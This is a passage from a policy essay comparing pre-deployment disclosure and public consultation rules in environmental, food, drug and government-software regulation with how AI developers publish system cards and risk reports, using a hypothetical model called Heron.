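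The Interior Department used the same sequence for its own rule but did make some changes. It answered more than 6,600 comments, according to WilmerHale's *Department of the Interior Finalizes NEPA Procedures* (2026). In response, it put the procedures for choosing a review's lead and contributing agencies back into its binding regulations. Comments on a rule already in force can therefore improve its details, much as readers persuaded Anthropic to clarify two passages of its published Responsible Scaling Policy. Neither example suggests that late comments often reverse the main decision.

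An AI company would do better to copy the older version of environmental review. It would publish a draft system card that set out the alternatives, including a delayed or narrower release, and say which it preferred and why. After a fixed comment period, it would publish a final card with its replies to the comments, then wait again before giving customers access. The company would also need a rule on internal use of the model before release, because if Heron's engineers rebuilt their work around the model while outsiders were still commenting, the company would find it much harder to shelve.

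A company's documents might stay shorter than an agency's, because no court would examine them for omissions. But a company that expected lawsuits would still have reason to write long, cautious documents. California is already suing OpenAI partly over its public statements about testing.

### Applicants' studies in EU food safety

In both American procedures, the government mainly publishes its own analysis. EU food-safety law also requires publication of studies that a company has commissioned on its own product. Those studies are closer to an AI developer's tests of its own model.

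A company that wants to sell a new food additive, for example, pays for safety studies and includes them in its application. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses the risk and gives an opinion. The European Commission then decides, usually with the member states, whether to allow the additive. Outsiders once struggled to see the studies, and a dispute over the weedkiller glyphosate made this a political issue. Under Regulation 2019/1381, which has applied since March 2021, EFSA publishes the non-confidential parts of the studies once it has accepted the application as valid, while its own assessment is still at an early stage.

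EFSA then consults the public, usually for about three weeks, on whether any other relevant scientific data or studies exist. A toxicologist who knows of a contradictory experiment can help, but someone who thinks the additive is unnecessary has to take that argument to the politicians. A developer could likewise ask biologists whether they know of better tests of Heron's pathogen skills. This would be more manageable than asking everyone whether the company should release the model.

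The company can ask EFSA to keep some information confidential, such as details of a manufacturing process or its commercial relationships. The information must be of a type listed in the law, and the company must show that publishing it could significantly harm its interests. EFSA decides, and the company can challenge a refusal in the EU courts. EFSA can still publish confidential information if its conclusions about foreseeable health effects depend on it. Under SB 53, by contrast, the developer initially decides what to redact.

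Members of the public have less power to go to court. An opinion from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) is legally only advice, so a challenger generally has to wait for the decision that relies on it and then show a right to contest that decision. Early publication is still useful because a scientist can send EFSA a missing study without proving a legal interest.

The regulation also covers studies that companies might prefer not to submit. A company must notify EFSA of any study it commissions to support an application before the study begins, and so must the laboratory if it is in the EU. If the company later leaves a notified study out of its application without a good reason, EFSA can't accept the application as valid.

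AI developers could adopt this rule fairly easily. Suppose Heron's company ran five versions of its pathogen test and published only the one with the lowest score. If it had registered all five in advance, readers would know that four results were missing. It could register a test's purpose and general method without revealing dangerous questions. Outsiders still couldn't detect a test that the company never registered, unless an independent laboratory or an employee reported it. EFSA can also refuse to process an incomplete application, whereas a developer that broke its own registration rule could still sell its model.

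### Drug reviews and refusal letters in the United States

The FDA keeps most of a drug application confidential until it approves the drug. The main exception is when it consults an advisory committee of outside experts. The FDA and the company prepare papers on the evidence, and the agency normally posts them at least two full business days before the meeting. People can send comments or speak during a public session, which usually lasts about an hour. The committee often votes, but the FDA does not have to follow its advice or reply to each speaker.

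Two days may be enough for a specialist who already follows the drug to review the papers, but most other people would struggle to read them, let alone check the statistics. The FDA's timetable therefore works better for preparing a public discussion among experts than for consulting the public.

The papers can be unusually frank. Those for a November 2020 advisory committee meeting on aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, contained both a favourable account of the evidence and a highly critical review by one of the FDA's own statisticians. When the agency asked whether the company's one positive trial could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked, none of the 11 voting members said yes. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 on different grounds. It concluded that the drug reduced deposits of a protein in the brain and that this was reasonably likely to help patients. Three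 committee members resigned after the approval.

Publishing the experts' disagreement let doctors and patients see that the agency had overruled its advisers and why those advisers objected, although it did not prevent the approval. If Heron's company published the biologists' disagreement before launch, customers could judge the decision in the same way, even if the chief executive went ahead. But the biologists might write less candidly next time.

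When the FDA decides not to approve an application in its present form, it sends the company a complete response letter listing the deficiencies. The company can correct them and apply again, so the letter usually comes in the middle of the process. For a long time the FDA left it to companies to announce these refusals. In a 2015 *BMJ* study, FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases. The releases contained about 14% of the statements in the letters, and companies issued no release for 11 of the letters.

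The FDA began publishing the letters in bulk in July 2025, starting with more than 200 for products it had since approved. In September it added 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and said it would release new letters promptly after sending them, with trade secrets and confidential commercial information removed. Outsiders can now learn about a serious problem while the company is still trying to fix it. They don't get a formal chance to comment, but doctors, investors and competing researchers can compare the letter with what the company tells them.

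The closest equivalent in AI to the FDA's letters would be a developer's account of a model it decided not to release, such as GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's account would name the two safety evaluations on which the model did worse than its predecessor, give the scores and explain what would have to improve before OpenAI reconsidered. OpenAI could publish this without waiting for a law. Readers would still have to trust OpenAI to list every serious problem, because no outside regulator would have written the list.

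## How governments disclose their own automated systems before use

Like an AI developer, a government that builds or buys software to help decide who gets a visa assesses its own system, and the officials doing the assessment often work for the department that wants to use it. Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States all require agencies to publish some information about such software. Agencies follow these rules unevenly, and in most cases outsiders can't tell how many required documents are missing.

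### From questionnaire to safeguards in Canada

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has bound federal departments since 2019. It covers any system that makes an administrative decision about a client or helps an official make one. An administrative decision is one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The directive applies to simple rule-based software as well as machine learning, but exempts systems still in testing.

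A department must first complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a scored questionnaire. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the version current in May 2026 has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The questions on data and on effects on people account for almost two-thirds of the risk points.

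Canada's immigration department, IRCC (2023), gave one of its systems a risk score of 52 and a mitigation score of 35. On the current scale, the risk score is

52 / 169 ≈ 31%

of the maximum, which puts the system at Level II, moderate impact. Mitigation reduces the score only if the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, which means 62 or more. The department then deducts 15% from its risk score. With 35 points, the immigration department gets no deduction.

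The level determines the safeguards. These are some of the main ones in the 2023 text of the directive, which the government has since amended:

| Level | Share of maximum score | Published expert review | Who makes the final decision | Special approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | Software may decide alone | None |
| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | Software may decide alone | None |
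| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human | Head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The deduction can therefore change the rules that apply. A system with a risk score of 90 is at 53% of the maximum, which puts it at Level III. If its department earns 62 mitigation points, the score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the system drops to Level II, where it may make decisions without a human. Consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department could consult nobody and still qualify for the deduction.

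The instructions also have a department choose the lowest-scoring option when it doesn't know the answer to a question, so on risk questions, not knowing counts as low risk. If Heron's company scored its model this way, skipping a dangerous-capability test would make Heron look safer.

Risk scores from different assessments may not be directly comparable. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool that manages employment-insurance work show a risk score of 30 and Level I. Those for a tool that reduces a backlog of insurance cases show a lower score, 27, but a higher level, II. The two assessments probably used versions of the questionnaire with different maximum scores.

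### What Canadian departments publish, and when

A department fills in the questionnaire twice, at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) made clear that the department must publish the second version before launch. By then it must also publish the findings of any expert review, in full or as a summary.

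This is stricter than the American state AI laws, which let a developer publish its report at release. But the directive sets no minimum time between publication and launch and gives the public no right to comment on the draft. The department also does not have to publish its first assessment, which it writes while the design is still easy to change.

Even a published assessment may not answer the questions of the people a system affects. In its assessment of software that sorts visitor-visa applications by risk, the immigration department warned that it might withhold the software's rules to protect the integrity of the immigration system. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares that assessment and the expert review of the software with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The official documents stressed transparency and procedural safeguards, while applicants were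 trying to work out the decision criteria by comparing their cases with those of strangers. Applicants also described long, uncertain waits as a harm in themselves, which the assessment didn't adequately capture. Reddit posters aren't a representative sample of applicants, but their questions show what the documents left out.

### Counting Canada's missing assessments

Departments have published few assessments compared with the number of AI systems they seem to have. CJME, a Canadian radio station, reported that the public register listed 18 assessments when the researcher Joanna Redden had counted about 300 federal uses of AI. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reported 22 published assessments by August 2024.

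In November 2025 the Government of Canada released a broader list, a register of more than 400 systems at 42 institutions (*Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). The 22 assessments would cover about 5% of those systems, but that isn't a compliance rate, because the register includes early experiments and many finished tools that make no decisions about anyone. In *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), Das, Tessono and colleagues analysed all 409 entries and found that departments used 86% of the systems internally. Some of those could still need an assessment, because an official may use an internal tool to decide a citizen's case, and the directive has covered hiring and staff screening since 2023.

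The government may not know the true rate either. A few months before the register appeared, Kara Beckles, a Treasury Board official, said there was no "full and complete list" of federal AI projects, according to a Canadian Press report carried by Global News (2025). The register is a step towards such a list, but Das and Tessono's team found that it contained little information about how much discretion officials keep or how they deal with uncertain results. Those details would help a reader judge whether a system needed an assessment.

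The law scholar Teresa Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, suggested linking each entry to its assessment where one is available. If departments also had to mark each entry's assessment as "published", "not required" or "overdue", a journalist could find the overdue ones in minutes, and any exemption claim would be public. The government consulted the public on the register's next version between January and March 2026.

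A department that breaks the directive faces whatever measures the Treasury Board considers appropriate under Canada's financial administration law. The directive sets no fixed penalty and does not make a system's funding depend on publication. Compliance deadlines have also changed. According to *SCITUS* (2026), existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, seven years after the directive first took effect.

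### The British transparency records

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard gives public bodies a template to fill in for each algorithmic tool. The first part is a short public summary of what the tool does, why the body uses it and whom to contact. The second part is more technical and covers the tool's role in decisions, its data, its design and its risks. Central government must publish records for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact directly with the public.

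The UK government introduced the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021 and at first left it voluntary. The government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reported 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them from the previous 12 months, so the voluntary period had produced about six. The government had more tools than these early records showed. By October 2023, outside researchers had identified 55 for the Public Law Project's *The Tracking Automated Government register* (2023).

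Making the standard compulsory was probably the main reason for the increase, but the central team also began working with departments' chief data officers to find tools that belonged in the repository, according to the Open Government Partnership. The government then promised to publish records by the end of 2025 for every tool covered by the rules that departments had identified by March 2025. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, says that the government kept this promise and that the total had reached 125 records by April 2026. The Tesseract Academy's undated *Algorithmic transparency corpus* contains 136 records from 73 public bodies.

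The promise covered government departments but not the public bodies attached to them, although the standard is compulsory for those too. English councils aren't covered. If a body has no records in the repository, a reader can't tell whether it has no relevant tools, has an exemption or has failed to report. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows bodies to withhold information that could endanger health and safety, hinder law enforcement, damage commercial interests or help people game a process. These grounds are reasonable, but a public note of each exemption would make their use easier to check.

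The British standard is also a weak example of disclosure before use. The deadline for records came nine months after the government had identified its tools, so the records were bound to cover software that officials were already using. Such a record can help someone contest a decision, but it comes too late for anyone to argue against adopting the tool.

### Federal agencies in the United States

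Since the E-Government Act of 2002, American federal agencies have had to complete a privacy impact assessment before developing or buying a system that handles information about identifiable people. The assessment explains what the agency will collect, why, and who it will share the data with. The agency must publish it "if practicable", though it can withhold sensitive or classified details. If the agency requests funding for the system, it must also send a copy to the Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget.

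The budget requirement gives officials a practical reason to write the assessment, but outsiders have much less power over whether it appears. When the Commerce Department announced in 2018 that it would ask about citizenship in the census, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued because the department had not completed the necessary assessments. In 2019 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the group had no standing to sue because it hadn't shown the required kind of injury, so the court never decided whether the department had broken the law.

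Most US federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. OMB guidance from April 2025 adds requirements for "high-impact" systems, which are a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system and assess its impact before deploying it. Agencies had a year to make existing systems comply or stop using them. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, but the agency must publish a summary of the waiver. The guidance doesn't require agencies to publish the impact assessment, so the public may learn that a system exists but not why officials thought it was safe.

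Early inventories were incomplete. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported in December 2023 that 20 of the 23 agencies it reviewed had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, but only five had given complete information on every use. Because the auditor named the agencies and the gaps, Congress and reporters knew which agencies to ask about the missing information.

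### Oakland's vote before purchase

Some American cities require elected councillors to approve surveillance technology before the city acquires it. Oakland, California, adopted its rule after a dispute over the Domain Awareness Center, a planned hub for video and other data from the port and the wider city. The council accepted federal money for the project in 2013. Residents objected at public meetings, and in March 2014 the council voted to confine the centre to the port and airport.

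Oakland's 2018 ordinance requires a department that wants a new surveillance tool to write an impact report and a proposed policy for its use. The report covers how the tool works, what it costs and how it could affect civil liberties. The city's Privacy Advisory Commission, made up of residents, reviews both documents in public and makes a recommendation. The council then holds a hearing and votes. It may approve the tool only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs and that no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would work as well. Departments need this approval even for donated technology, with exceptions for emergencies. Anyone can sue to enforce the ordinance.

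The commission's advice doesn't bind the council. In December 2025 the council approved a contract for cameras from Flock Safety, a maker of licence-plate readers, although the commission had recommended against it. Opponents of the cameras had the documents and a chance to speak before the city signed.

Most evidence on whether hearings change purchases comes from individual cases like these. Public pressure fairly clearly shrank the Domain Awareness Center, but this happened before the ordinance and after an unusually large campaign. A count of rejected purchases would miss tools that police departments dropped because they didn't want to defend them in public, as well as technology that officials didn't recognise as covered by the ordinance. *Municipal surveillance regulation and algorithmic accountability* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2019) found that Seattle employees working under a similar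 ordinance sometimes didn't realise that a surveillance tool relied on algorithms or machine learning.

### Why departments comply with some rules and not others

Oakland's rule makes publication hard to skip because officials cannot lawfully make a purchase until the people who receive the report have voted, and they cannot vote without the report. A Canadian department can usually start using a Level I or II system without asking anyone outside the department, so busy staff can easily postpone the assessment. At Level IV, the Treasury Board must approve the system and can refuse until the paperwork is complete.

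A requirement for approval doesn't guarantee an honest document, since a department that wants a camera will describe it favourably. Someone outside the department has to be able to challenge what is missing. In Oakland, any resident with a lawyer can do this. The census case shows that even a clear duty to disclose may be of little use to outsiders who can't get a court to hear their case. An auditor or a newspaper can also challenge some omissions if it has a complete list of systems to check against.

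Heron's company could copy the approval step by barring its board from voting on a launch until the draft system card has been public for four weeks. It could also publish a list of every model its staff use widely, with a link to each assessment or the word "overdue". The list would reveal to competitors that unreleased models exist, but it wouldn't have to give their names or abilities. Anthropic disclosed two such models in August 2026 as Model 1 and Model 2. Because the company would keep the list itself, outsiders couldn't see a model it left off, just as they can't see a Canadian system that nobody has registered.

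## Who takes part when information comes early

If Heron's company published its draft system card four weeks before launch, outsiders would have time to object. But someone with a useful objection would still have to hear that the draft exists, understand it, reach the decision-makers while they can still change the plan, and get an answer from them. If any of these steps fails, the launch may go ahead as if the company had published nothing.

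Suppose a university biologist teaches the laboratory techniques that Heron's pathogen test covers. She doesn't follow AI news, so she probably never hears about the draft. If a colleague forwards it, she finds a score of 63% but no sample questions, so she can't tell whether the test resembles real laboratory work. The only contact address belongs to customer support, which takes ten days to pass her message to the safety team. By then the company has promised customers a launch date. Shevlane and colleagues advise against such firm promises because developers may need to switch to a smaller or less risky model. If the safety team reads her message but never replies, she is unlikely to spend a weekend reviewing the next model's card.

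### Ninety rules on toxic air pollution

American environmental regulation provides unusually detailed evidence of how these steps fail. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, followed 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution from the first recorded contacts to the changes made after adoption. Each rule limited emissions from one kind of plant, such as boat factories or coke ovens. Law students coded the agency's logs of letters, calls, meetings and comments, and its summaries of the important comments and what it did about them.

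The EPA worked on a rule for almost four years, on average, before publishing a proposal and opening it to formal public comment, usually for 60 to 90 days. During those four years it logged an average of 84 informal contacts per rule with industry, nine with state regulators and 0.7 with public-interest groups, or about 120 industry contacts for each one with a public-interest group. Formal requests for information produced another 86 written exchanges with industry per rule.

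The EPA had good reason to talk to factories, because it had to base each limit on the best pollution controls already in use and the factories knew most about those. But the contacts also let companies influence the proposal before anyone else saw it. Wagner and colleagues quote an interview in which a corporate official described spending about nine months on a 300-page draft regulation, which the company gave the EPA before the agency had really started work. Public-interest groups may not have known that the agency was planning a rule, since they didn't receive its requests for information.

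Once the EPA published a proposal, anyone could comment, but the imbalance continued. Industry commented on all 90 rules and public-interest groups on 48% of them. Industry sent an average of 35 comments per rule, about 81% of the total, and public-interest groups sent 2.4. About 19% of public-interest groups' comments arrived after the deadline, compared with 9.5% of industry's. The EPA has no legal duty to consider late comments.

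Few people could have learned about the rules from the news. Major newspapers covered only 12 of the 90, in 32 articles over 19 years, and about 60% of that coverage appeared after the comment period closed. Public-interest groups sent an average of 9.7 comments on each rule that newspapers covered and 1.4 on each of the others. The coverage may have prompted more groups to comment, but the groups' involvement may also have led newspapers to cover those rules.

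The EPA identified about 22 significant points per rule in the comments and changed the rule in response to 13 of them. About 83% of the changes weakened the rule. The EPA rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one. Rules with more industry comments tended to have more weakening changes, with a correlation of 0.56.

These last results are less reliable than the counts of contacts and comments. A badly drafted rule would attract more comments and also need more corrections, so the correlation doesn't prove that the number of comments mattered. The EPA's summaries usually didn't name the commenters, and the researchers assumed that industry had asked for the weakening changes. They couldn't tell large changes from small ones. Their coders also often disagreed. The agreement score for changes that favoured public-interest groups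 was only 0.36, and the researchers considered anything well below 0.75 weak.

Environmental groups had more influence outside the comment process. The EPA issued 66 of the 90 rules under court-ordered deadlines, and the researchers believed that environmental groups had brought most or all of the lawsuits. Suing over a missed deadline is cheap and usually works, while arguing about technical matters such as coke oven emissions requires an engineer. In the few cases that courts decided on the content of a rule, the groups successfully challenged five rules out of six.

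For Heron, the months before the draft card correspond to the EPA's four years. During that time, selected customers, outside testers and government officials may use the model and discuss it with staff, so a 30-day comment period could easily be a minor part of the outside influence on the launch. The imbalance could also be worse than at the EPA, because the EPA had a legal duty to limit pollution, whereas Heron's company makes the decision itself and wants to sell the model.

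The company could log its outside contacts, as the EPA does. It would publish the draft card with a list of the organisations it had consulted about the launch and what each had asked for. The biologist would then know if a large customer had pressed for a weaker filter. She still wouldn't have the same access to the company, but she could address the customer's argument in her comment.

### Whether openness makes people accept a decision

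Early publication might be worthwhile even if it rarely changes a launch, because people may accept a decision more readily when they have seen how it was made. The political scientist Jenny de Fine Licht and her colleagues tested this idea in several experiments.

*Open Procedures and public legitimacy* (De Fine Licht and Naurin, 2010) describes a study of upper-secondary students in Sweden. The participants read about a school conference where teachers, students and the principal set rules on mobile phones and on complaints against teachers. In one version, the conference was secret and the representatives announced only their decisions. In another, it was also secret, but the representatives explained their reasons afterwards. In the remaining versions, students could watch by webcam. Some participants who read these versions also read an excerpt from the discussion, which showed either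 respectful argument or hard bargaining with threats.

Students who read about the secret conference but were given no reasons for its decision rated the procedure as less fair than everyone else did. Hearing the reasons afterwards worked about as well as being able to watch or reading the bargaining. Only reading the respectful argument worked significantly better than hearing the reasons alone. A later paper on the experiment, *Does transparency generate legitimacy?*, concluded that decision-makers could gain considerable acceptance by carefully explaining a decision made behind closed doors.

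This favours publishing Heron's reasons over the committee's minutes, at least as a way to win acceptance. But reasons published on launch day might win as much acceptance as reasons published a month earlier. The students rated procedures that had already ended, and nobody asked them to find a mistake.

Openness can also reduce trust. In another experiment, members of the public read that health authorities would stop funding in vitro fertilisation to pay for more psychiatric care for adolescents. Some versions explained who had made the decision and how, and in one of these a citizens' panel had advised. People who read nothing about the procedure trusted health institutions most afterwards. De Fine Licht and Naurin suggest that people dislike being reminded that someone has to weigh one group's health against another's. De Fine Licht (2014), in *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of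 Transparency Effects*, argues more generally that transparency is less effective when a decision involves trade-offs over life, death or well-being. That experiment had 1,032 participants, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2014).

AI risk decisions involve this kind of trade-off. When Anthropic explains why a model's benefits justify its risks, some readers will trust the company less just for making the comparison in public. Their distrust may be justified if the company has accepted a risk that they would reject. A company that wants trust has a reason to omit these comparisons, so a rule on early publication would have to require them.

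A more recent experiment tested the effect of consultation directly. In *Stakeholder consultations and the legitimacy of regulatory decision‐making*, Beyers and Arras (2020) gave 2,138 Belgian citizens and 228 company leaders a news article about a fictional European ban on conventional plastic food packaging. The articles differed only in whom the agency had consulted. The table gives the participants' average acceptance of the procedure, on a scale from 0 to 1.

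| Whom the agency consulted | Citizens | Company leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| A committee of business groups | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| A committee of citizen groups | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| A committee of both | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Anyone who wished to comment online | 0.44 | 0.39 |

Citizens rated a committee of business groups no higher than no consultation. They preferred a mixed committee even to an open consultation. Company leaders also rated the mixed committee highest, but there were far fewer of them, so its lead over open consultation could have been due to chance.

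Citizens' acceptance of the ban itself averaged around 0.7, no matter whom the agency had consulted. Fair procedure did seem to matter to people who disliked the result. Right-leaning citizens, who were generally less keen on the ban, accepted it more readily if they approved of the procedure. *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* found in two survey experiments that people considered a decision much more acceptable when it went their way.

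The citizens in the Belgian study belonged to a self-selected survey panel, and only 4.4% of the company leaders approached took part. Both groups read about a consultation but did not participate in one. Even so, the results give Heron's company little reason to expect a comment page to win over people who oppose the model's release.

### What AI companies have asked the public

In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues proposed that developers share a risk assessment for comment and critique before deploying a model. It would contain the test results and the developer's reasons for considering the model safe despite them. The developer might share it with auditors, outside researchers, regulators or the public.

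Since then, developers have given specialists and officials more early access than they have given the public, which usually still doesn't see a full assessment until launch day.

AI companies have consulted the public on other questions. For a study published in 2023, Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 12 industry practitioners and outside experts about public participation in commercial AI laboratories. The interviewees generally thought participation would help make AI beneficial to society, but they said it was expensive and scattered among separate teams, and that companies had little incentive to disclose what they did. The researchers concluded that the members of the public who took part gained no power over decisions and had little lasting effect. Twelve interviews can't show how common these problems were, but they help explain why staff's good intentions had not achieved more.

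Later that year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, published an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. They asked about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for an AI system's behaviour and vote on one another's suggestions. Anthropic turned the most widely supported rules into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. Roughly half of it overlapped with the company's own constitution. A small model trained on the public's version showed less social bias in tests than one trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well in language and mathematics. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights from this work to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

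OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025. More than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible answers to contested questions, and OpenAI compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The preferences mostly matched the document. Where they differed, OpenAI changed some passages and postponed or rejected other changes.

Both exercises therefore had some effect on how models answer people. Neither company asked its participants whether to train or release a model, how much risk of a catastrophe was acceptable, or which safeguards should be ready first. Those questions are harder to put to a panel because the evidence is technical and often secret. Unwelcome answers to them would also hurt a company most. OpenAI did not ask the public these questions before launching Astra in 2026 either.

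### Thirty or forty-five days for Astra

If OpenAI had promised to take public comments for 30 or 45 days before deciding whether to launch Astra, the earliest launch date would have depended on which of its posts started the comment period. OpenAI launched the model on 3 September.

| Comments open with | What commenters could have read | 30 days end | 45 days end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August warning | The conclusion that Astra might be Critical, without test names or scores | 6 September, 3 days after the actual launch | 21 September, 18 days after |
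| 18 August account of the training pause | More about safeguards, but no new evidence of Astra's abilities | 17 September, 14 days after | 2 October, 29 days after |
| 1 September test results | Evidence on abilities and on safeguards | 1 October, 28 days after | 16 October, 43 days after |

A 30-day comment period starting with the August warning would have delayed the launch by only three days, but people would have had nothing to analyse for most of that period. A company could satisfy a badly written rule by opening comments early and publishing the evidence at the end. The period should start only when the company publishes a draft card with results that a specialist can check.

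On that basis, OpenAI could not have launched Astra before October. It would also have needed time to read the comments and reply. The EPA took about a year and a half to turn a proposal into a final rule. A company could work much faster, but a serious reply would probably take at least a week or two.

The delay might have improved the decision. OpenAI revised the system card on 9 and 22 September, and the UK AI Security Institute's less reassuring findings about Astra became public later that month. If OpenAI had published the whole draft card on 1 September and waited 30 days, all this could have reached the people deciding on the launch before they decided. But without a launch to prompt it, some of this information might have appeared later. Outsiders may also have found some of the problems only by using the model.

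A 45-day consultation would have ended on 16 October, the month OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra. If a company releases a new model every six or seven weeks, a 45-day consultation on each one would fill almost all the time between releases. The company would be consulting on one model while testing the next, and people with little time would soon stop reading. The company could keep the long period for models that reach a new capability threshold or lose a safeguard, and use a shorter one for small updates.

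Training decisions would be harder to fit into a comment period. OpenAI mentioned on 18 August that its largest planned run was on hold, and restarted the run ten days later. A 30-day comment period would have kept it on hold until 17 September, and a 45-day period until 2 October. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that developers plan for pauses by having other useful projects ready to run on the idle computers, which would make a pause less wasteful. Still, OpenAI would have had to state what results it needed to see before it would restart the run, or commenters would have had nothing specific to discuss.

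The most serious drawback of waiting may be how competitors respond. Shevlane and colleagues warn that early test results could tell rivals about a coming product, and that rivals might then rush their own releases and spend less time on safety. If only one company waited 45 days, its rivals would have that much notice. A rule that applied to every frontier developer would remove most of that disadvantage, though rivals outside its reach would still benefit from the notice.

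### Whom to ask about what

Very few people can judge whether 20 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine are a fair test of a model's ability to break into computers. A company that wants their criticism should invite them by name and pay them, because a general request for comments may never reach them. It should also accept comments from anyone, since it won't know every expert. For example, an engineer who designed dust controls recalculated the EPA's cement test, though nobody at the agency had planned for it.

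Other decisions about Astra needed less expertise, such as how much warning hospitals and banks should get before a model that finds software flaws goes on sale, and which customers should have it first. Security engineers can estimate the consequences of each choice, but they have no special authority to decide who should bear the risk. A random sample of citizens could discuss such questions after hearing from experts on several sides. The exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that about 1,000 people can give a company usable answers about values, though neither included a question about severe risk.

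An open comment page would mostly attract organisations with staff to read long documents. For Heron these might be large customers who want the model soon, competitors, and a few well-funded AI safety groups. The company could balance them with a mixed committee, paying members from hospitals, consumer groups and universities for their time. The Belgian results suggest people would accept such a committee more readily than one made up of business representatives. But if the company picked all the members, it could choose critics who were unlikely to cause trouble, so an outside body would have to appoint at least some of them.

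The people at risk also live all over the world, and many will never use the model. Someone whose local hospital runs outdated software could suffer from a cyberattack that Heron made easier, but is unlikely to find an English-language comment page on the company's website. Sampling people from many countries, in their own languages, would bring in some of their views without giving their countries any say over the release. A company could also brief national cybersecurity agencies during the comment period, though some governments would be more interested in using the model's abilities than in protecting citizens from them.

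A private company can ignore everyone it consults, and it might run a consultation mainly to look responsible. This could backfire. Earlier research that de Fine Licht and Naurin review found that people react worse to having no say when someone explicitly reminds them of it, and that having a say with little influence can leave them more dissatisfied than having none. A company should therefore ask only about choices it is still willing to change, name them when it opens the consultation, and promise a written reply to every objection that could affect those choices. If Heron's launch date is fixed and only the filter can change, the company should ask about the filter and announce the date.

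## Information overload and how to reduce it

The biologist who could spot a flaw in Heron's pathogen test might miss it even if she has the full four weeks to comment on the draft card. The card may be too long for her to finish. It may report a test that no other company uses, so she can't tell whether 63% is high. Or the important detail may be in an appendix among dozens that don't matter. People call all three problems information overload, but shortening the card reliably helps only with the first, and careless cuts can remove the detail she needs.

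### How long the documents take to read

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August has 186 pages. At 500 words a page, that is 93,000 words. From 190 studies with 18,573 participants, Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. The report would therefore take

186 × 500 / 238 ≈ 391 minutes

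or about six and a half hours. That is enough to read each word once, without checking a calculation or looking up a reference.

Five hundred words a page is right for plain text but probably too high for documents with many charts. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 has 232 pages, according to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, and would contain 116,000 words at that density. But in a collection of 22 model and system cards from several developers, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, found that the system cards averaged about 30,700 words, with Anthropic's the longest. At 250 words a page, the August report would take about three and a quarter hours to read.

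Word counts give a safer estimate of a year's reading. An average system card takes just over two hours to read. Anthropic published at least eight between February and September 2026, which would take at least 17 hours, plus the time for two risk reports. All 22 cards in the collection total about 476,000 words, or 33 hours, but they span more than a year because they include the card for OpenAI's o3 from 2025.

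Thirty-three hours is less than a working week, and someone who follows AI for a living can manage it. Some of these readers want more detail. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes book-length analyses of new models, called OpenAI's shorter card for GPT-5.5 "stingy" beside Anthropic's, and in *GPT 5.5* he doubted that such thin testing would have caught a new danger. The biologist can't spend two hours on every model, but she needs only the pathogen section, since that is the only part she can judge. She has to know that the section exists and where it starts. In the OpenAI card for GPT-6 Astra, the section on dangerous capabilities begins on page 71, after those on health advice and factual errors.

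### Scores that readers can't compare

If Heron scores 63% on its company's pathogen test and a rival's model scores 48% on the rival's own test, Heron may be more dangerous, or it may have had an easier test or five attempts at each question. Someone who read both models' cards might still be unable to tell which explanation is right.

Campsie and colleagues found this problem throughout the cards they collected. Developers often run different tests, and even when they report the same one, they may use different versions, tools or settings. Some cards contain dozens of numerical results and others only a handful. Many familiar tests have also become too easy. Small differences mean little when every model scores close to the maximum, but a developer that switches to a harder test can no longer compare its new model with its old ones.

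Developers also choose which comparisons to publish. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, complained that Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always won. The clearest case was sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Such a comparison can mislead even if every number in it is correct. Google also reported that the results of its adversarial testing "satisfied required launch thresholds", which means little to a reader who doesn't know the thresholds.

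### Important facts among trivial ones

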